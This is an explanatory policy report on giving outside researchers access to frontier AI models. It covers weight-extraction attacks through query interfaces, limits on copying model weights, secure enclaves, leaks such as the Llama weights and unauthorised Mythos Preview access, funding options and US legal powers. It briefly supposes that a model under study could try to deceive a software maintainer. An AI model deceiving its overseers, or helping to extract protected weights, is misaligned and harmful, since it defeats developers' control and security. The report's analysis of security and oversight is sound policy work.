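Outsiders can learn a developer's secrets even through an ordinary interface. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models. They told OpenAI, which changed its interface. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes such reconstruction easier and might reveal weights, but they consider the danger manageable if the weights stay on the developer's servers.

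Copying the weights file directly is harder to do unnoticed. If the developer capped data leaving the research system at one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, copying the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take more than 11 days.

That cap would also block some honest work. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Recording all of them for a million tokens would take 2,000 gigabytes, twice the size of the model. The researcher would need computing time on the developer's system to analyse the data there, and could take out only the results.

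Company secrets can also leak through what evaluators remember. An evaluator who has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic may unintentionally give one a useful idea from the other. The usual remedy is separation of duties, where different people handle each client or each kind of secret. This is hard for groups like METR, which have few staff, and it leaves fewer people able to compare how two companies handle the same danger.

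Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI could instead summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. But an auditor who suspects a cover-up would have to trust that the summary omitted nothing important, and the company might be running the AI that wrote it.

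Redaction doesn't prevent every dispute either. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the fired researchers' letter, one of them, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

### Lessons from census and health data

Statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades. Researchers can use confidential US Census Bureau records in secure rooms at universities and other institutions. They swear to keep the data secret for life and can go to prison for up to five years if they don't. Officials check every result before it leaves the room. A comparable oath for AI evaluators would be stronger than a confidentiality agreement, but it would need a law.

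OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying health records, has researchers write their code using dummy data, then runs it on the real records without showing those records to anyone. It lists every run in a public log. Its first big study, in 2020, used the records of more than 17 million adults to look for risk factors for death from Covid-19. An AI developer could likewise let outsiders write a test on a small open model and then run it on the frontier model. Bucknall and Trager also recommended a special interface for outside research.

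Models are harder to contain than records. An official can usually tell whether a table of averages identifies a patient, but it is much harder to tell whether thousands of pages of a model's answers contain something a terrorist could use. Unlike a record, a model could also try to deceive a software maintainer during the study. This method suits planned tests better than exploration, in which each answer determines the next question.

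Two newer techniques would reduce how much the developer and the tester have to trust each other. One is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer could put in the model's weights and the tester could put in secret questions, and neither would see what the other put in. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

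A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. For example, it could prove that a safety score came from the model it sells rather than a safer version. These proofs are slow to produce for large models. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving the 30,000 queries needed to find an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 queries would take about ten months on the same hardware. Charnock and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient before people can rely on them for frontier-size models.

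### Logging and delayed publication

Logs help a developer catch misuse and investigate accidents, but they also reveal an evaluator's test questions. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a possible compromise for business customers, where Anthropic keeps none of their data but still monitors automatically for misuse. This would work less well for evaluators, because tests for dangerous abilities look like misuse and would repeatedly trigger the monitoring. An independent body could instead hold the logs and open them only after a serious incident.

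Delaying publication gives a developer time to repair a flaw before criminals read about it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days. With the same delay, a study of a frontier model could come too late to help decide whether to release the model. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting privately to the developer and a regulator immediately, then publishing after a fixed period unless a court agreed to a longer wait. Without a fixed limit, a company could use security as an excuse to suppress an embarrassing result.

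### Known leaks through access programmes

Few leaks through access programmes are publicly known. The clearest case dates from February 2023, when Meta began sending the weights of its first Llama models to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted a copy online for anyone to download, and Meta could not get it back. The case is a good reason not to give researchers the weights of a dangerous model, but such a leak is much less likely when researchers only use a model on its developer's servers.

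Another case involved Mythos Preview, which a handful of people in a private online chat group began using on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that they still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

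David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also assumed, without giving evidence, that China had already gained access. He is right that a leak becomes more likely as more people have access, but the known route was through a contractor, not a partner or a university.

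A short public list of such incidents doesn't prove that access programmes are safe, because companies have little reason to publicise them and may not detect them all. The list does suggest that developers should apply the same scrutiny to their own workforce. Anthropic's contractors had far more chats with its biological-weapons filters turned off than a few evaluation groups could have in a short test. A developer that accepts this can't easily argue that 20 vetted evaluators, working under closer supervision, would be too dangerous.

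Keeping outsiders away also harms security, because outsiders find weaknesses that a company has missed or played down. If Anthropic had refused METR access, it would have kept more secret the unpublished examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring, but it would not have improved the monitoring.

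## What a mandate would cost and whether the law allows one

When outsiders use a developer's machines, both the supervision and the computing cost money. A law requiring developers to provide access has to settle who pays, and in the United States that choice also affects whether the law would survive in court.

### The price of accounts for 100,000 researchers

A ChatGPT Pro account costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so 100,000 accounts would cost $240 million a year at list price. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of access.

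| Access | Price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus for 100,000 researchers | $20 a month | $24 million |
| ChatGPT Pro for 100,000 researchers | $200 a month | $240 million |
| The fastest Pro plan for 100,000 researchers | $500 a month | $600 million |
| Research agents for 5,000 heavy users, billed by use | $3,750 a job, one job a week | $975 million |

The last row assumes that 5,000 of the 100,000 researchers each run a large job every week at the April price of Claude Mythos Preview. Their jobs would cost four times as much as Pro accounts for all 100,000. If they each ran one job a month instead, the bill would fall to $225 million. A law that promised researchers "access" without limiting use would therefore leave whoever pays for it with an unpredictable bill.

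Subscriptions are cheaper partly because they allow less. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* prohibits subscribers from extracting data automatically, so large automated studies would still be billed by use.

The accounts would cost $240 million, about 3 per cent of NSF's budget of nearly $9 billion. Congress could afford that, but unless it added the money, NSF would have to fund fewer projects. If Congress accepted the White House's proposal to cut NSF's budget to $4 billion, the accounts would take 6 per cent of it.

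OpenAI has pledged more than $250 million for outside research through 2027, according to Axios. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that the pledge also covers other programmes, including $50 million of AI resources for universities. Those resources plus a year of Pro for 100,000 people would cost $290 million at list price. So OpenAI either expected to spend much less than the list price or couldn't have kept its original offer within $250 million. The accounts it has offered since are cheaper. A year of Pro for the 20,000 researchers who had joined by mid-November is worth $48 million, and a year of Plus for 150,000 more is worth $36 million, which together is about a third of the pledge.

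### Why the list price differs from the developer's cost

Subscription prices have to help cover salaries, model training and profit, but the developer would pay most of the salary and training costs even without the extra researchers. Serving them mainly adds the cost of the chip time and electricity their requests use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that OpenAI could afford its free accounts because it had made its models cheaper to run, partly by using its own coding agent to improve its software.

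With a flat fee, the developer's profit also depends on the mix of light and heavy users. Suppose a plan is priced at $200 a month, and 90 per cent of subscribers use $50 of computing a month while 10 per cent use $800. The average is $125, so the developer makes money. If heavy users made up 25 per cent of a free programme, the average account would cost the developer about $238, more than the list price. Paying customers can also use more computing than their fees cover. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it more than expected.

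When chips are scarce, free access also displaces paying customers. OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions on 10 September 2026 because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, and resumed on 30 September, according to *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). If OpenAI had been required to add 100,000 researchers that month, it would have had to turn away other customers or give everyone less. Giving away chip time that would have sold for $200 costs the developer $200, even if the chip time costs only $50 to provide.

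The returning plan had the same price but about half the usage allowance, measured at OpenAI's usage prices. OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour usage cap would make up for this. Existing subscribers moved to the lower allowance at the end of October. A law that entitled researchers to "a $200 plan" would have lost much of its value within weeks, so a mandate should specify an amount of computing or a number of tasks.

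A mandate could also let companies process requests outside the busiest hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold delayed processing, with results within a day, at half price. This delay would suit a linguist analysing old newspapers, but not a defender responding to an attack.

Deep access uses fewer chips but more staff time. If 20 evaluation groups each needed two of a developer's engineers, at $500,000 per engineer a year, the total would be $20 million a year. The developer might object more to losing 40 engineers than to spending the money.

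### Ways to pay

The simplest option for a government is to require developers to provide access at their own expense. American hospitals in Medicare, for example, must stabilise emergency patients who can't pay, and Congress provides no separate fund for this care. Large developers could absorb the cost of ordinary accounts. Anthropic spent $240 million on compute and infrastructure about every two days between July and September. But a company that earns nothing from a group of users has little reason to serve them well, and a fixed requirement would be a heavier burden for a new developer than for OpenAI.

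The government could instead buy access at a regulated price, as it regulates what some utilities charge. A regulator would need to know the developer's costs, which are secret and change fast. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a price that was fair in January would be 13 times too high a year later. Negotiation may work better for basic access. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. They presumably hoped to charge more later, so the price may not stay low.

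Vouchers would let researchers, rather than officials, choose a supplier, and developers would have to compete for the money. A $2,400 voucher could buy a year of ChatGPT Pro, credits for Claude or 1,200 hours on an H100 chip to run an open-weight model. But vouchers can't buy anything developers won't sell, and when chips are scarce, they may only raise prices.

A levy would make the industry pay without requiring each company to serve researchers for free. A levy of 0.6 per cent on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending would raise about $240 million a year if spending continued at its July to September rate. American telephone companies already pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises connections for schools, libraries and rural areas, and the Supreme Court upheld that system in 2025. A levy is probably the fairest way to fund a large programme, since it can grow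 with each company's size and lets researchers choose their supplier. Developers would pass some of it on to their customers.

The government could also require access in exchange for something companies want, such as land or electricity. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. A one-gigawatt centre can run roughly 700,000 H100-class chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If the site's lease reserved 1 per cent of them for public research, scientists would get about 7,000 chips, more than Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has. They would not get access to the tenant's models unless the lease required that too, and the tenant might be a cloud company with no frontier model to share.

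### What a president can order alone

An American president can tell federal agencies what to do, but needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to give orders to a private company. The leading case is from 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

No existing act clearly authorises a president to demand an AI model for testing. Ball and Frazier considered three candidates. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either would require a stretched reading that courts would probably reject. When they wrote, the Supreme Court had already struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the first act. Export-control law, which the Commerce Department used in June, can stop a company from supplying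 a model to foreigners but doesn't oblige it to supply one to anybody.

The third candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents of both parties have used widely.

### The Defense Production Act

One of the two main powers in Title I of the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government used it after Hurricane Maria in 2017 to prioritise contracts for food, bottled water and temporary housing in Puerto Rico, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. If the Pentagon had needed more of OpenAI's capacity last September, it could have used this power to be served before other customers.

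Under the other power, the president can make a company accept a contract, or can allocate goods and services on conditions he chooses. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think even this reporting requirement stretched the Act, because Congress meant the government to use the power to inspect firms' books and records for weak points in defence supply chains. Requiring developers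 to give officials a working model to test would go further than requiring reports.

After Hegseth threatened to use the Act to get Claude without Anthropic's two limits, Rozenshtein concluded that the legal answer depends on what the government demands:

- **The same model on new terms.** The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such service to anyone, and the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.
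- **A retrained model.** Removing limits built into Claude's training looks much more like making a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand.

The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding would have been awkward for Hegseth, who had told Anthropic he had many other vendors. An order on behalf of university chemists would be even harder to justify, because their work mostly has little to do with defence.

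The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic instead of using the Act, so no court has ruled on these questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that giving the administration "tools to extort American companies" was not why Congress passed the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The threat can work without a court victory, because refusing an order is a crime and few companies would want to risk prosecution to test the law.

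Most of the Act will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A stopgap funding law moved the date from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit the Title I priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. By August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If the House bill becomes law, a president would have to declare an emergency before using those powers to compel a developer.

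### Trade secrets and compensation

Congress has much more power than the president, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and objected that the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public.

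The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law gave companies notice of how the agency might use their data. Monsanto could then choose whether to submit it in return for permission to sell, and the Court found no taking. Where there was a taking, the company could claim compensation but could not block the programme.

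For AI, this suggests that Congress should announce access rules in advance and apply them only to future models. A developer that then releases a model, knowing that officials may inspect it, would have a weak claim. The claim would be strong if the government published secrets that a developer had earlier given CAISI under a promise of confidentiality.

Developers could answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took from growers to support prices. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide which of the two products a frontier model more closely resembles. The comparison with pesticides is stronger for a rule covering a model that can hack into power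 stations than for a rule whose only aim is to give scientists free computing.

Inspection is easier to defend legally. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally don't count as takings. That exception could cover an evaluator who works inside a company under a licensing law, though it would fit a professor pursuing an unrelated project less well. Under a 2015 ruling, companies must usually also have a chance to challenge an inspection demand before being penalised for refusing it.

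Publication is the riskiest form of access, because a secret loses its value once everyone knows it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Upadhyay and colleagues defend their plan for small public "analog" models by comparing it to the disclosures drug companies make so that others can produce generics. But drug companies get years of patent protection in return, and the analog plan offers developers nothing similar. Compensation for publishing a full frontier model could exceed the $490 million estimated cost of training Grok 4, since courts normally base it on market value.

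Paying a fair price would remove most of these objections. An unfunded mandate costs taxpayers the least at first, but it is the option most likely to lead to a claim for compensation.

### Free-speech claims

Developers could also argue that a mandate forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The argument is strongest against forced retraining. If choosing how Claude responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would make Anthropic express a view it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected expression. Several justices questioned how far this protection extends to decisions made by algorithms, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI.

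A duty to let outsiders use or test an unchanged model is easier to defend. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that cut federal funds to universities unless military recruiters got the same access to students as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. A rule giving vetted researchers the same access as business customers would resemble that law.

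Reporting duties fall in between. Companies often have to disclose plain facts about their products, such as ingredients. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer is therefore more likely to defeat a demand for its opinion on whether its model is "safe" than one for the number of security incidents it had last year.

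### Conditions on contracts, land and power

A government has more freedom as a buyer. It can refuse any model whose developer won't allow a thorough inspection. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" in the Pentagon's AI contracts needed no new act of Congress.

But the condition has to relate to the purchase. In 2021 President Biden used federal procurement law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority. A clause giving officials deep access to models the government buys would be legally much safer than one making the supplier open all its models to universities. The Supreme Court has also barred the government from using funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

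Contracts don't always give the government much leverage either. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million to keep its two limits, and by the autumn it was spending that much on computing in about two days. Access to electricity and federal land may matter more to companies that are short of both. The federal government can set terms when it leases its land. But a city that demanded computing time in return for a building permit would have to show that the demand was related to the project's effects on the city and roughly proportional to them.

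### Essential facilities in Europe

European competition law offers another way to compel access. A dominant company may have to share an "essential facility", meaning something its rivals can't do without. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test. A refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate competition from the firm that wants access, the facility is indispensable, and there is no objective justification for refusing. The newspaper lost because it had other ways to deliver its papers.

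The court relaxed this in 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with it. If a company built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. The company can still refuse on security grounds, and may charge a suitable fee. A start-up could make a similar argument against a developer that sells its model to thousands of firms but excludes a competitor.

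Anyone seeking access under competition law would first have to show that the developer is dominant, which is difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely and open-weight models are only months behind. Competition law also protects markets, so it offers little to a historian or safety researcher who doesn't compete with anyone. American law offers even less. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said it had never recognised an essential-facilities doctrine and warned that forced sharing can discourage investment.

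### How much new law each proposal needs

The table orders the main proposals for the United States from the least new law to the most.

| Proposal | New law needed | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts or vouchers for researchers | Money from Congress, but no new powers | Developers can still refuse to sell deep access |
| Inspection rights in federal contracts | New contract terms | A developer can walk away from the contract |
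| Computing for research in return for federal land | New lease terms, and perhaps a statute | It could slow construction and may provide chips without models |
| Protection for good-faith testers | A short statute | Attackers could pose as testers |
| A levy to fund access | A statute and a body to spend the money | Customers would pay much of it |
| A government right to inspect models | A statute with deadlines, confidentiality and appeals | Voluntary testing is quicker and companies may share more |
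| A right of access for vetted researchers | All of that, plus vetting and a pricing rule | Approval could take longer than a model stays at the frontier |
| A duty to publish analog models | A statute, and possibly compensation | Attacks found on the small model may work on the large one |
| Equal access for the public | A statute controlling when companies may use their own models | It would give criminals the same tools as defenders |

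Government inspection would require less new law than a right of access for researchers. Congress can copy the rules for banks and pesticides, and it is already a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Researchers would need a comparable duty of secrecy, which would conflict with their need to publish. The analog mandate is legally harder still because no court can restore a secret after publication. Upadhyay and colleagues would disagree. They expect regulators to enforce the mandate through existing laws, and they think the analog models are too small to reveal much of commercial value.

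Whether existing law lets the government compel a developer to supply the armed forces depends on what the government wants. If it only wants an existing model sooner, the Defense Production Act is enough while it remains in force. If it wants a model without the developer's limits, the Act might be enough, and if it wants the model retrained, Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI in any case. The best argument for relying on the Act is that a president could issue an order within days during a war. But a company that obeyed under protest could also ask a court within days to suspend the order, and the judge would have to interpret a law written for steel mills and tank factories.
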